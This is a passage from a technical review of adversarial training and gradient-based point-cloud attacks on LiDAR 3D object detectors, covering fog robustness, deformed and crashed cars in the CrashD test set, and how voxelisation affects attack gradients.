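A gradient attack then perturbs all the points, including those that the initialisation left in place. It raises PointRCNN's loss by changing each coordinate by up to 0.001 of its value. For example, a point 30 m ahead and 2 m to the left can move up to 3 cm forward or back and 2 mm sideways. No point can move more than a thousandth of its distance from the sensor, which is similar to a LiDAR's ordinary measurement error.

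Batten and Lomuscio keep return strengths fixed during the attack because letting the attack change them too gave worse results. They suggest that the larger attack space kept the detector from converging. They attack only PointRCNN's first stage, which proposes the boxes, because its loss is differentiable. They do not report how many gradient steps the attack takes.

Real fog can replace a distant car's echo with one a few metres from the sensor, and shifting points by 3 cm cannot imitate that. If training on the attack helps in fog, it is probably because it makes the detector less dependent on exact point positions.

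### Results in recorded fog

Batten and Lomuscio trained PointRCNN for 50 epochs on the 3,469 clear training scans of Seeing Through Fog. They tested it on 1,847 clear scans and 1,732 foggy ones, which matches the number of scans in the dataset's light-fog and dense-fog test sets combined. For comparison, they also trained it on fog from Hahner and colleagues' 2021 simulator. The table gives AP for easy objects, first in clear weather and then in fog. "Adversarial" means initialisation followed by attack.

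| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only (standard training) | 68.9 / 39.5 | 35.4 / 19.5 | 44.2 / 21.0 |
| Simulated fog only | 29.5 / 32.3 | 5.6 / 10.6 | 16.6 / 10.1 |
| Adversarial only | 66.0 / 35.7 | 33.3 / 27.5 | 43.8 / 24.8 |
| Clear plus simulated fog | 71.9 / 43.1 | 25.8 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 18.9 |
| Clear plus adversarial | 72.2 / 45.0 | 33.3 / 32.4 | 39.6 / 19.9 |

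For cars, training on clear plus adversarial data gives the best scores in both conditions. In fog, it scores 5.5 points higher than standard training but only 1.9 points higher than training on clear plus simulated data.

Pedestrians gain the most from adversarial training. In fog, it raises their AP 12.9 points above standard training and 6.2 points above training on clear plus simulated data. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 6%" over simulation comes from this class. In clear weather, pedestrian AP falls by 2.1 points with adversarial data and by 9.6 points with simulated data.

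For cyclists, training on clear plus adversarial data scores below standard training in both clear weather and fog. Adversarial data alone does better in fog, at 24.8, and adding clear scans made the detector worse at finding cyclists even in clear weather. Batten and Lomuscio call this counter-intuitive and suspect that the adversarial and ordinary training objectives compete. When they switched from adversarial to ordinary training, performance dropped suddenly and then slowly recovered.

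Competing objectives can't be the whole explanation, because training on clear plus simulated data, which involves no attack, also scores below standard training on cyclists. Chance may also contribute, since the dense-fog scans contain so few cyclists.

Training on simulated fog alone worked very badly, with car AP in clear weather falling to 29.5. Hahner and colleagues instead mixed several fog densities with clear scans, and PointRCNN lost no accuracy on easy cars in clear weather. Batten and Lomuscio do not say which densities they used. The choice matters because *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with three fog densities, also found that training on several densities works better than training on one. Training on both clear scans and simulated fog is therefore a fairer comparison for adversarial training.

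### What the initialisation and the attack contribute

Batten and Lomuscio also trained detectors with only one of the two steps, and with the attack applied to simulated fog. The next table uses objects of moderate difficulty because one score for easy pedestrians looks like a misprint. For training with the attack alone, the paper reports 17.6 for easy pedestrians in fog but 26.4 for moderate ones. In all other rows, the easy score is higher, by at most two points.

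| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only (standard training) | 69.4 / 40.0 | 32.8 / 17.5 | 43.7 / 21.0 |
| Initialisation only | 70.4 / 36.6 | 26.2 / 17.4 | 37.0 / 16.6 |
| Attack only | 67.0 / 34.3 | 32.9 / 26.4 | 40.7 / 15.0 |
| Initialisation and attack | 68.1 / 36.3 | 32.0 / 26.0 | 42.7 / 24.8 |
| Simulated fog only | 30.8 / 31.9 | 3.9 / 10.0 | 16.6 / 10.1 |
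| Attack on simulated fog | 22.2 / 19.7 | 4.3 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 8.0 |

For pedestrians in fog, the attack alone raises AP by 8.9 points, the initialisation alone adds nothing, and the two together do no better than the attack alone. For cars in fog, each step lowers AP, and so does the combination. For cyclists in fog, each step alone lowers AP by 4 to 6 points, but the two together raise it by 3.8. This is hard to explain and may again reflect the small number of cyclists.

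None of these altered training sets includes the original clear scans, but the best results in the main table depend on them. Batten and Lomuscio did not train on clear scans plus only the initialisation or only the attack, so we don't know which step produces the gain for cars, or whether both are necessary.

Adversarial training on simulated fog gave the worst fog scores in the table. Batten and Lomuscio point out that the simulator weakens every return in the scan, while their initialisation changes only a few points. They think the task became too hard to learn in 50 epochs because the attack also kept changing the data. This is plausible, since training on simulated fog was already failing without the attack. They didn't try combining attacked simulated fog with clear scans, which may still work.

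Another missing control is random noise of the same size as the attack. Results from a related task suggest that it could be a strong competitor. In *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clear-weather scans to assign a class to every LiDAR point, then tested them on scans recorded in fog, rain and snow. Their basic augmentation jitters the points at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 (1 to 5 cm, if the unit is metres), and deletes 20% to 80% of them.

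The random changes raised the average IoU over classes from 31.4 to 38.7 without any weather physics or adversary. An earlier method that learns which points to drop reached 39.5. The random changes also lowered IoU on clear scans from 62.7 to 60.4. These results are for segmentation and may not carry over to detection, but if random jitter can help this much, PointRCNN's pedestrian gain may not require gradients.

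### Is the method really free of simulation?

Batten and Lomuscio call their method simulation-free, but they describe its initialisation under the heading "Simulation-driven Initialisation". The ring of false points and the idea of moving distant points both come directly from the fog simulator.

The two methods are more alike than their formulas suggest. Hahner and colleagues' published algorithm calculates both the fog's echo and the object's echo as multiples of the point's original strength, so that strength cancels out when it compares them. At a given fog density, the simulator therefore moves all points beyond a certain distance and leaves nearer ones in place. The initialisation does nearly the same, except that its user sets the number of points instead of the fog density. It also does not weaken the remaining returns.

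Like the simulator, the initialisation needs the distance R′, a detail of the sensor's optics that is usually unpublished. It avoids the numerical integration, but that may not save much computation. Batten and Lomuscio observe that the fog's echo peaks at the same distance for every point the simulator moves. A program could therefore calculate the echo once per fog density and reuse it, but the attack adds computation for every scan in every epoch. The paper describes simulation as computationally intensive but gives no timings.

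Only the attack without initialisation is simulation-free, and it lowered AP in fog for cars and cyclists. Its potential advantage is that it doesn't depend on the type of weather. Batten and Lomuscio tested only in fog, although Seeing Through Fog also contains thousands of snowy scans, where a ring of false points fitted to fog should matter less.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The biggest problem is Batten and Lomuscio's weak baseline. Hahner and colleagues trained the same detector, PointRCNN, on the same clear scans and scored it with the same IoU thresholds. Without any fog training, their detector reached 80.1 AP on easy cars in clear weather, 71.3 in light fog and 44.0 in dense fog. Batten and Lomuscio's standard detector reached 68.9 in clear weather and 39.5 on light and dense fog combined, which is lower than Hahner and colleagues' score in dense fog alone.

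The difference is larger still for pedestrians. Hahner and colleagues' detector, trained only on clear scans, scored 41.7 on easy pedestrians in dense fog. Batten and Lomuscio's best score was 32.4, on a test set in which more than half the scans have only light fog. Batten and Lomuscio's 12.9-point gain therefore starts from an unusually low score, and a better-trained detector may improve much less.

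Shorter training probably explains some of this, since Hahner and colleagues trained for 80 epochs and kept the version that did best on separate validation scans. Shorter training may also favour the combined training sets. If these contain every scan twice, once clear and once altered, the detector gets twice as many updates in 50 epochs as in standard training, and an undertrained detector would benefit from the extra updates whatever the alteration was. Car AP in clear weather rose by about 3 points with either kind of altered data, while simulated fog barely changed it in the longer training of Hahner and colleagues. Comparing the two combined sets with each other avoids this problem, assuming they are the same size, but the advantage for cars is then only 1.9 points.

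The IoU thresholds are also loose, at 0.5 for cars and 0.25 for pedestrians and cyclists. A pedestrian box 0.8 m long can be 48 cm out of place and still count as correct, compared with 27 cm under KITTI's rule. Hahner and colleagues introduced these thresholds because no detector exceeded about 24 AP on moderate cars in dense fog under the strict ones. They argue that a rough detection in fog is better than none, which seems reasonable.

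But the choice of thresholds can change the result. Under the strict thresholds, PointRCNN's gain from simulated fog in dense fog shrank from 3.0 to 1.5 points for moderate cars and from 5.1 to 0.7 for pedestrians. The mean over the three classes went from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 0.7. Batten and Lomuscio report no strict scores, so their pedestrian gain could also shrink under those thresholds.

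They also report only one score for each setting, from a single training run. Scores for pedestrians and cyclists are sensitive to the perturbation budget, and the paper does not say whether they chose the budget on separate validation scans. A difference of 1.9 points in one run of one detector on one dataset is weak evidence that adversarial training beats simulation. The 6.2-point difference for pedestrians is more interesting but needs repeating with a stronger baseline.

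There appears to be no published replication as of late 2026. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* cites the method in one sentence as simulation-free training but does not test it. The paper does have a suitable test, which uses recordings that combine LiDAR and radar. Detectors are trained on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested on fog, snow and overcast skies, which were not in the training data. The paper's own method uses radar to repair the features that the network extracts from the LiDAR scan. Its AP, averaged over weather conditions, was 5.2 points higher than that of the better of two existing LiDAR-radar detectors.

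*WILD SAM* (2026) combines physically simulated scans with pseudo-labels, which are produced by a model instead of a person. For both detectors it tested, simulation alone improved somewhat on training with summer data, and the combination did better than either method alone. The comparison did not include adversarial training.

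## Can deforming cars in training help a detector recognise crashed and unusual ones?

Batten and Lomuscio's attack moved a point at a distance of 30 m by about 3 cm, which is too little to make an intact car look crashed. Crashed cars, classic cars and car models from other countries can differ from the training data by much more, and labelled scans of them are scarce. In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) tried to make up for this scarcity by deforming ordinary cars in the training scans by up to 30 cm, in ways chosen to mislead a detector.

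Deforming cars in training raised AP on simulated wrecks by 3 to 11 points and barely reduced performance on ordinary scans. But PointPillars, the detector studied most closely, already found nearly all of these wrecks without it, and its gain came mostly from fitting boxes to them more accurately.

### How 3D-VField deforms a car

The method first learns a set of deformations and then trains a new detector on deformed cars. It stores each deformation as a vector field, a lattice of arrows that fills a car-sized box. The box is 4.6 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high, with one arrow every 20 cm, for a total of 23 × 9 × 8 = 1,656 arrows. Each arrow gives the direction and distance to move nearby LiDAR points. The same arrows work for any car because the program stretches the lattice to fit that car's box.

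To learn the arrows, Lehner and colleagues take a finished PointPillars detector and keep its parameters fixed. They apply the arrows to every car in the KITTI training set and adjust them by gradient steps to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{q} \mathrm{IoU}(q^*, q)\, \log(1 - s_q).$$

The sum runs over all boxes q that the detector proposes with a confidence s_q above 0.1, and q* is the true box. Well-placed boxes with high confidence add most to the sum. With an IoU of 0.8, for example, a box adds 1.84 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.55 at a confidence of 0.5. Lowering the sum therefore reduces the detector's confidence in well-placed boxes, until it misses the car or gives a misplaced box a higher confidence.

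Without further limits, this would scatter a car's points into shapes that no car has. Lehner and colleagues therefore limit the arrows to 30 cm and let each point move only along its sensor ray, the straight line from the LiDAR to the point. If u is the unit vector along the ray and v is the arrow, the point can move only by

$$r = (v \cdot u)\, u.$$

So a 20 cm arrow at 60 degrees to the ray moves the point by 10 cm. This matches how the sensor works, because a dent in a door changes the distance at which a beam meets the metal but not the beam's direction. The method neither adds nor removes points.

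The program also averages the movements r₁ and r₂ suggested by the two nearest arrows, so that neighbouring points move together. If these arrows are at distances d₁ and d₂ from the point, the final movement is

$$m = \frac{r_1/d_1 + r_2/d_2}{1/d_1 + 1/d_2}.$$

If the nearer arrow is 5 cm from the point and would move it 20 cm towards the sensor, and the other is 15 cm away and would move it 20 cm in the opposite direction, the point moves 10 cm towards the sensor. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, gives this formula. The 2021 paper has d in place of 1/d, which is probably a misprint because it would give the farther arrow more influence.

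A single vector field works poorly because cars face the sensor at every angle. An arrow that points along the ray for a car seen from behind points across it for a car seen from the side, where it moves nothing. The optimiser therefore learns a separate field for each of 12 groups of cars, each covering 30 degrees of viewing angle. Repeating this from six different random starts gives 72 fields and about 120,000 arrows.

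The arrows then stay fixed while a new detector trains on KITTI. In each scan, the program picks one car at random and deforms it with one of the six fields for its viewing angle. Deforming half the cars in each scan instead made PointPillars do worse on Waymo than training without the method, and deforming all of them lowered its AP on KITTI from 77 to 59.

This procedure is looser than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which attacks the network as it trains. The attack here targets an earlier detector, so the new one never trains against its own current weaknesses. But its training needs no extra gradient computations, and arrows learned on PointPillars can also be used to train other detectors.

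### A test made of simulated crashes

Lehner and colleagues used crash simulation to test detectors, not to train them. They built a test set called CrashD with BeamNG, a driving simulator that computes how car bodies crumple. CrashD has 15,340 scenes and 46,936 cars, half of them damaged. The simulator scanned each group of damaged cars, repaired them and scanned them again in the same places, so every damaged car has an intact copy.

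The cars include 12 normal models, of types common in Germany and the United States, and 7 rare ones, mostly old cars plus a wedge-shaped sports car. In each crash, another vehicle hit the car from the front, rear or side, starting from one of three distances to cause light, moderate or hard damage. A simulated LiDAR modelled on KITTI's then scanned the cars from 10 to 40 m away, with the damage facing the sensor and no car hiding another.

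CrashD places its cars in an otherwise empty car park. This isolates the effect of a car's shape, but it also removes the poles, hedges and walls that a detector might confuse with a wreck on a real road. Lehner and colleagues advise against training on CrashD because, without such objects, a detector could learn that anything rising from the ground is a car.

### Results on wrecks and on American roads

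Lehner and colleagues trained three detectors on KITTI, each with and without deformed cars, and tested them on KITTI, CrashD and Waymo. The baselines used standard augmentation. The table gives AP for cars without and with the deformations, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for Waymo and 0.7 for the other tests.

| Test | PointPillars | SECOND | Part-A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, moderate | 77.1 → 77.1 | 78.7 → 78.6 | 79.2 → 79.3 |
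| Waymo | 40.9 → 44.6 | 42.5 → 43.5 | 49.8 → 56.1 |
| CrashD, normal, repaired | 65.2 → 68.0 | 72.7 → 76.5 | 83.1 → 88.8 |
| CrashD, normal, crashed | 43.7 → 52.9 | 56.7 → 60.5 | 63.3 → 73.8 |
| CrashD, rare, repaired | 34.1 → 43.4 | 41.9 → 47.5 | 74.0 → 81.1 |
| CrashD, rare, crashed | 22.5 → 30.4 | 32.8 → 36.1 | 52.3 → 61.3 |

All three detectors improved on every test outside KITTI. Part-A² gained the most on Waymo and on crashed cars, even though the deformation vectors came from an attack on PointPillars.

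Comparing damaged cars with their intact twins separates better handling of damage from better detection in general. Damage to normal cars lowered PointPillars' score by 21.5 points when it was trained without deformations and by 15.1 when it was trained with them. For Part-A², the loss shrank from 19.8 to 15.0 points. For SECOND, it stayed at 16.0 because the detector improved as much on intact cars as on damaged ones. With rare cars, the loss grew slightly for PointPillars and SECOND because detection improved more on intact cars than on damaged ones.

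Among damaged cars, training with deformations most clearly helped with normal cars that had been in hard front and rear collisions. PointPillars improved from 28.6 to 40.6 on these cars, but only from 60.6 to 62.0 on repaired versions of the same cars. Rare cars with hard side impacts remained difficult, and PointPillars reached only 22.1 on them after this training.

All these scores are for cars, a limitation that *MDT3D* (2023) also points out. Lehner and colleagues' 2023 extension gives some reason to check other classes. It applied the method to Cylinder3D, a network that assigns a class to every LiDAR point. On ordinary KITTI scans, deforming cars in training left the IoU for cars unchanged, raised it for people from 73.8 to 77.1, and lowered it for bicycles from 47.2 to 33.4.

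### Why stronger attacks made worse training data

Lehner and colleagues also trained PointPillars with four existing attacks, which compute a separate alteration for each car. The iterative gradient attack is a form of PGD. The Chamfer attack limits the average distance between old and new points, so it can move a few points very far. The third attack adds 10% to a car's points, and the fourth removes the 10% that matter most to the detector. In the table, an attack succeeds if the detector no longer produces a box with an IoU above 0.7 for the altered car.

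| Alteration in training | Attack success rate | Waymo | Normal, crashed | Rare, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | – | 40.9 | 43.7 | 22.5 |
| Iterative gradient attack | 95.9% | 39.9 | 41.9 | 23.7 |
| Chamfer attack | 99.8% | 40.5 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| Adding points | 91.6% | 40.6 | 38.0 | 24.2 |
| Removing points | 86.1% | 40.3 | 48.9 | 28.1 |
| 3D-VField | 63.4% | 44.6 | 52.9 | 30.4 |

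The four attacks fool the detector more often than 3D-VField, but training on them lowered AP slightly on Waymo. Training on three of them also lowered AP on normal crashed cars. Lehner and colleagues optimised the four attacks on the same cars they used to measure success, whereas 3D-VField's arrows came from other cars. This makes the success rates not quite comparable, but it doesn't affect the AP scores.

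Lehner and colleagues think the strong attacks produce shapes that are no longer recognisable as cars, so learning to detect them teaches a detector little about real cars. The results for the attack that removes points fit this explanation, because it leaves the remaining points in place and training with it generalised best of the four on CrashD.

They then tested 3D-VField with some of its parts missing, always with the 30 cm limit.

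| Version of 3D-VField | Attack success rate | Waymo | Normal, repaired | Rare, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | – | 40.9 | 65.2 | 22.5 |
| All constraints, arrows not learned | 10.1% | 41.6 | 62.9 | 21.8 |
| Learned arrows, no other constraints | 97.7% | 41.0 | 60.4 | 27.6 |
| Learned arrows, movement along the ray | 59.5% | 41.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 |
| Full method, with smoothing | 63.4% | 44.6 | 68.0 | 30.4 |

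Learning the arrows produces most of the gain on rare crashed cars, with or without the constraints. Nearly all of the gain on Waymo appears only with smoothing. Smoothing also made the attack slightly stronger, so a weaker attack is not always more useful for training. Using 360 viewing-angle groups instead of 12 gave a weaker attack, with a success rate of 45%, and no gain on Waymo. The kind of deformation seems to matter more than its strength, although raising the limit above 30 cm lowered accuracy on KITTI.

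The test with unlearned arrows may not be a fair control. The arrows start with random components of at most 1 cm, and if they kept these values, they moved points by no more than a centimetre or two. Random deformations of up to 30 cm might have worked better. For Cylinder3D, much of the benefit came without learning. Its IoU for cars on Waymo was 72.1 with standard training, 78.8 with unlearned arrows and 82.4 with learned ones.

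The gain on Waymo also depends heavily on the settings. With one viewing-angle group instead of 12, or without smoothing, PointPillars scored between 40.4 and 41.0, about the same as with standard training. The results tables give one score per setting, so some of the improvement to 44.6 may be due to chance.

### Missed cars or badly fitting boxes?

With standard training, PointPillars found 97.7% of the 11,657 normal crashed cars when an IoU of 0.5 counted as a match, but only 58.1% at the stricter threshold of 0.7. Its AP of 43.7 on these cars therefore doesn't mean that it missed many of them. For rare crashed cars, the shares found were 97.9% at 0.5 and 39.7% at 0.7. Training with deformations raised the share found at 0.7 to 65.4% for normal crashed cars and 50.9% for rare ones.

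Outright misses, which matter more for safety, also fell. The number of normal wrecks without any box above an IoU of 0.1 dropped from 172 to 15, and the number of rare ones from 87 to 7. These relative reductions are large, but they involve only about 1% of the wrecks.

Training with deformations also reduced false alarms. In the scenes with normal wrecks, PointPillars produced 4,644 false boxes at an IoU of 0.5 after standard training and 852 after training with deformations. With standard training, it produced almost as many (4,077) in the repaired scenes, so debris from the crashes can't be the main cause of the false boxes. However, the scenes are set in an empty car park, which is a poor place to measure false alarms, and the reduction may be smaller on a busy street.

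The 2023 extension suggests why the boxes fit better. Lehner and colleagues found that most fields of learned arrows pull one corner of the car towards the sensor and push the opposite corner away. The car then looks slightly rotated, and the detector rotates its box to match. For a car 4.6 m long and 1.8 m wide, rotating an otherwise perfect box by 16 degrees lowers its IoU to 0.7. Training on such cars, with the true heading as the label, probably teaches the detector to estimate headings more accurately.

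They also trained PointPillars with arrows learned against Cylinder3D. These arrows mostly lack this rotation, because rotating a car does little to make Cylinder3D misclassify its points. They did not improve AP on Waymo (40.7) or on normal crashed cars (42.8), but they raised it on rare crashed cars from 22.5 to about 28. This supports the idea that better headings explain the gains on Waymo and normal crashed cars. Detection of rare cars seems to benefit from a wider range of training shapes as well.

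### How much of the gap is size?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, had already traced poor results on unfamiliar cars to a simpler cause, differences in car size. The best-selling car in Germany was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 m long, while in the United States it was the Ford F-Series, a pickup truck about 5 m long. LiDAR measures only the near sides of a vehicle, so the detector has to estimate the full size from the cars it trained on. If the predicted box is 20% too short and 10% too small in both width and height, its IoU is at most 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which is below the 0.7 threshold.

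Wang and colleagues trained PointRCNN on KITTI and tested it on Waymo, where it scored 12.3 AP on cars of moderate difficulty. The same detector trained on Waymo scored 67.9. They then gave each detected car a box of the true size but kept the predicted position and heading. This raised AP to 63.0, so wrong sizes explain about nine-tenths of the gap.

Their remedy, statistical normalisation, needs only the average car size in the target country, which is available from sales figures or vehicle registrations. It adds the difference between the two countries' averages to every car's box in the training data, scales the points inside to fit, and fine-tunes the detector on the result. This raised AP on Waymo to 49.4. Fine-tuning on ten labelled Waymo scenes instead raised it to 55.3.

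Lehner and colleagues tried the same rescaling with PointPillars, using the average box sizes in Waymo and CrashD.

| Training | Waymo | Normal, repaired | Normal, crashed | Rare, repaired | Rare, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.9 | 65.2 | 43.7 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| Deformation | 44.6 | 68.0 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| Rescaling | 49.3 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 48.2 |
| Both | 51.3 | 92.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 76.4 |

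Rescaling gained 29 points on normal crashed cars, about three times as much as deformation, although it adds no dents. It also reduced the loss from damage to normal cars from 21.5 to 6.8 points. This is probably because a box of the wrong size barely passes the 0.7 test on an intact car, so a small extra error from damage makes it fail. If so, errors in box size explain much of the apparent difficulty with damage.

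The comparison favours rescaling in some ways, since rescaling includes extra fine-tuning and uses information about the test cars. It also corrects only the average car size, which is of limited use for a single odd vehicle. But it takes little effort, and a developer adapting a detector for another country should probably try it first.

Training on deformed cars still helps after rescaling. On rare crashed cars, it added 28 points to the rescaled detector but only 8 to the standard one. This makes sense if rescaling corrects a box's size and deformation corrects its heading, because a box with either one badly wrong can miss the 0.7 overlap threshold. On Waymo, where the threshold is more lenient, deformation added only 2 points after rescaling.

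Differences between sensors may explain part of the remaining gap on Waymo. *GBlobs* (2025), a study of how detectors generalise across four driving datasets, attributes poor transfer to each LiDAR's sampling pattern, which depends on its number of beams and vertical field of view. Deforming cars along their rays doesn't change this pattern. The problem should be smaller on CrashD because its simulated LiDAR imitates KITTI's.

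### Real wrecks

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have trained a detector on deformed cars and tested it on real damaged ones, partly because there is little data. *Towards Vision Zero* (Zimmer, Greer and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 accident datasets, of which only two include point clouds. One, DeepAccident, is simulated. The other is the team's own Accid3nD, which contains 111,945 labelled frames of motorway traffic, with real collisions, overturned vehicles and fires.

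Accid3nD would be a difficult test for a detector trained on KITTI. Its sensors are on gantries above the road instead of on a car roof, and the labelled objects are 245 m away on average, compared with a range of 10 to 40 m in CrashD. Zimmer and colleagues generated the labels with camera-based detectors and then corrected them by hand. The resulting boxes may not be accurate enough for an IoU threshold of 0.7, particularly around overturned cars.

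*Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), from the same group, describes a related dataset containing ten sequences of real motorway crashes. The experiments on it test whether a system can detect an accident from vehicle tracks and camera images. They don't measure how well a LiDAR detector places boxes around the damaged cars.

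## How do gradient-based attacks on point clouds work, and how vulnerable are detectors?

The vectors learned by 3D-VField move only the points on cars, and only along the laser's rays. An attack on a recorded scan can instead move any point in any direction. Zhang and colleagues adapted three attacks from research on single 3D objects and tested them on eight detectors. One moves points, another removes the points that most influence the detector, and the third adds points.

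When an attack can move each point by up to 10 cm, PointPillars falls from 67.2 to 4.9 mAP on KITTI, while Voxel R-CNN keeps 80% of its score. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the gradients used in the attack are unreliable for detectors that average points within voxels.

### Moving, removing and adding points

The first attack looks for an altered scan X_a that raises the detection loss but stays close to the original scan X. It minimises

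$$J(X_a) = -L_{\text{det}}(X_a, G) + \lambda\, D(X, X_a),$$

where G is the list of true boxes, D is the combined size of all the shifts and λ sets how much they count. Each iteration takes a step against the gradient of J and then enforces the limit ε:

$$X_a^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left(X_a^{t} - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla J(X_a^{t})}{\lVert \nabla J(X_a^{t})\rVert_2}\right).$$

Dividing the gradient by its own length means that α alone sets the size of the step. The clipping treats each point separately. If a point started at p and the step takes it to p̂, it ends up at

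$$\tilde p = \begin{cases} \hat p & \text{if } \lVert \hat p - p\rVert \le \epsilon, \\ p + \epsilon\,\dfrac{\hat p - p}{\lVert \hat p - p\rVert} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the limit ε is 10 cm, clipping moves a point that has shifted 12 cm straight back toward its original position until it is 10 cm away. Zhang and colleagues use 40 iterations with a step size of α = ε/30, so without clipping a point could move up to 13 cm. The attack can also move a point off the ray of the beam that recorded it, which an error in the measured range could not do.

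The second attack removes points. It gives each point a saliency score, the length of the loss gradient at that point:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial p_i} \right\rVert_2.$$

The attack deletes the highest-scoring points over ten rounds, recalculating the scores each round because a point's importance depends on which other points remain. The score only approximates the effect of deleting a point, since it measures the effect of moving the point slightly.

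The third attack adds points by copying those with the highest saliency scores and shifting the copies with the same update rule, leaving the original points in place. It adds 164 points to a KITTI scan and 500 to a Waymo scan. Its penalty D is the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each original point to the nearest point in the altered scan, plus the same average in the other direction.

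### Damage on KITTI

The table gives each detector's clean mAP and its mAP ratio under the three attacks. The first attack could move every point by up to 10 cm, the second removed 2% of the points, and the third added points and could shift them by up to 30 cm. PDV is a two-stage voxel detector that also uses point density, and 3DSSD is a single-stage detector that works on raw points.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Points moved | Points removed | Points added |
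|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | 74.4 | 80.2% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| Part-A² | 74.9 | 75.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| SECOND | 69.6 | 70.8% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
| PDV | 75.9 | 61.6% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 49.8% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% |

Even small shifts harm the weakest detectors. When points can move at most 3 cm, PointPillars loses almost half its score, while Voxel R-CNN loses 3%. PDV scores highest on clean data but is more vulnerable to moved points than the simpler SECOND. It is also the most sensitive to removed and added points, probably because it uses the number of points in a proposed box to estimate its confidence.

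Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of attack on two of these detectors in *LiDAR-SHIELD*. With shifts of up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept 10.6% of its mAP on KITTI and 3.5% on scans from the CARLA driving simulator. SECOND kept 65.5% and 73.2%. The agreement is reassuring, but Gkillas and colleagues used the same number of iterations and step size, so they would probably have missed the same weaknesses.

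Zhang and colleagues conclude that moving points is the strongest of the three attacks. This is true on average, but the first four detectors in the table, which all average the points in each voxel, lose more accuracy when the attack removes 2% of the points than when it can move all of them.

### Why voxels disturb the attack

Most voxel detectors begin by replacing the points in a voxel V with their average position. If the voxel holds N points, then

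$$f_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p_i \in V} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}.$$

Every point in the voxel therefore has the same gradient, and the attack pushes them all in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues consider this a handicap because the attack can't tailor the shift to each point. It is a handicap when it would help to push some points into the next voxel and leave others behind. But while the points stay in their voxel, the detector receives only their average, so individual shifts would gain nothing.

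The larger problem is that points cross into other voxels. The version of SECOND that Zhang and colleagues attacked uses voxels 5 cm wide, 5 cm long and 10 cm high, so a 10 cm shift can move a point two voxels away. If the point was alone, its old voxel becomes empty and the network stops applying its filters there. If the new voxel was empty, the network starts applying them there. The gradient is calculated for a fixed set of occupied voxels, so it doesn't account for either change.

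Zhang and colleagues tested SECOND by keeping each voxel in its original place and changing only the average stored in it. With changes limited to 10 cm, SECOND kept 98.6% of its mAP. This suggests that it relies mainly on which voxels contain points and hardly at all on where the points lie within them. If so, the attack follows a gradient for position within a voxel, which has little effect on the detector's output.

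When Zhang and colleagues assigned the moved points to new voxels, as a working detector would, the attack slightly improved detection. With shifts limited to 7 cm, SECOND scored 103.2% of its clean mAP. When they reversed the direction of every shift, the ratio fell to 85.7%. Which direction does more damage depends on the voxel size, as the next table shows for a limit of 10 cm.

| Voxel size in SECOND | Original direction | Reversed direction |
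|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 cm | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| 10 × 10 × 20 cm | 101.1% | 74.2% |
| 16 × 16 × 40 cm | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 89.6% | 101.8% |

With large voxels, most points stay in the same voxel and the original gradient direction works slightly better, as expected from a valid gradient. With small voxels, only the reversed direction does much harm. Zhang and colleagues found this by trial and do not explain why reversal works. They also used the reversed direction in their other attacks on voxel detectors, so the 70.8% for SECOND in the table of KITTI results comes from moving points opposite to the gradient direction.

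The shared gradient may also explain why removing points works better on these detectors. All the points in a voxel have the same saliency score, so the attack tends to delete them together and empty the voxel, which is the kind of change SECOND seems sensitive to.

Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, call the voxel-crossing problem a lagged gradient and propose a correction. They write the network's output at voxel x as o(x)g(x), where o(x) is 1 if the voxel contains a point and 0 otherwise, and g(x) is the result of the filters. By the product rule,

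$$\frac{\partial (o\,g)}{\partial x} = o\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\,g.$$

An ordinary attack treats o as a constant and drops the second term. Tao and colleagues keep that term and replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve that has a usable slope near the voxel's boundary. They also include nearby empty voxels that a point might enter in the next step, which increases the number of voxels by about half.

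Tao and colleagues tested the correction on segmentation networks. On indoor scans, with perturbations limited to 1 cm, the ordinary attack lowered the mean IoU from 72.2 to 55.5 and the corrected attack lowered it to 11.5. The difference was much smaller on driving scans with the Cylinder3D network, where the ordinary attack lowered the mean IoU from 66.9 to 36.9 and the corrected attack lowered it to 31.2. They attribute this to the point coordinates that Cylinder3D receives as input, which give the ordinary attack better gradients. SECOND also receives coordinates, so the driving result is probably the better guide to how much the correction would strengthen attacks on voxel detectors.

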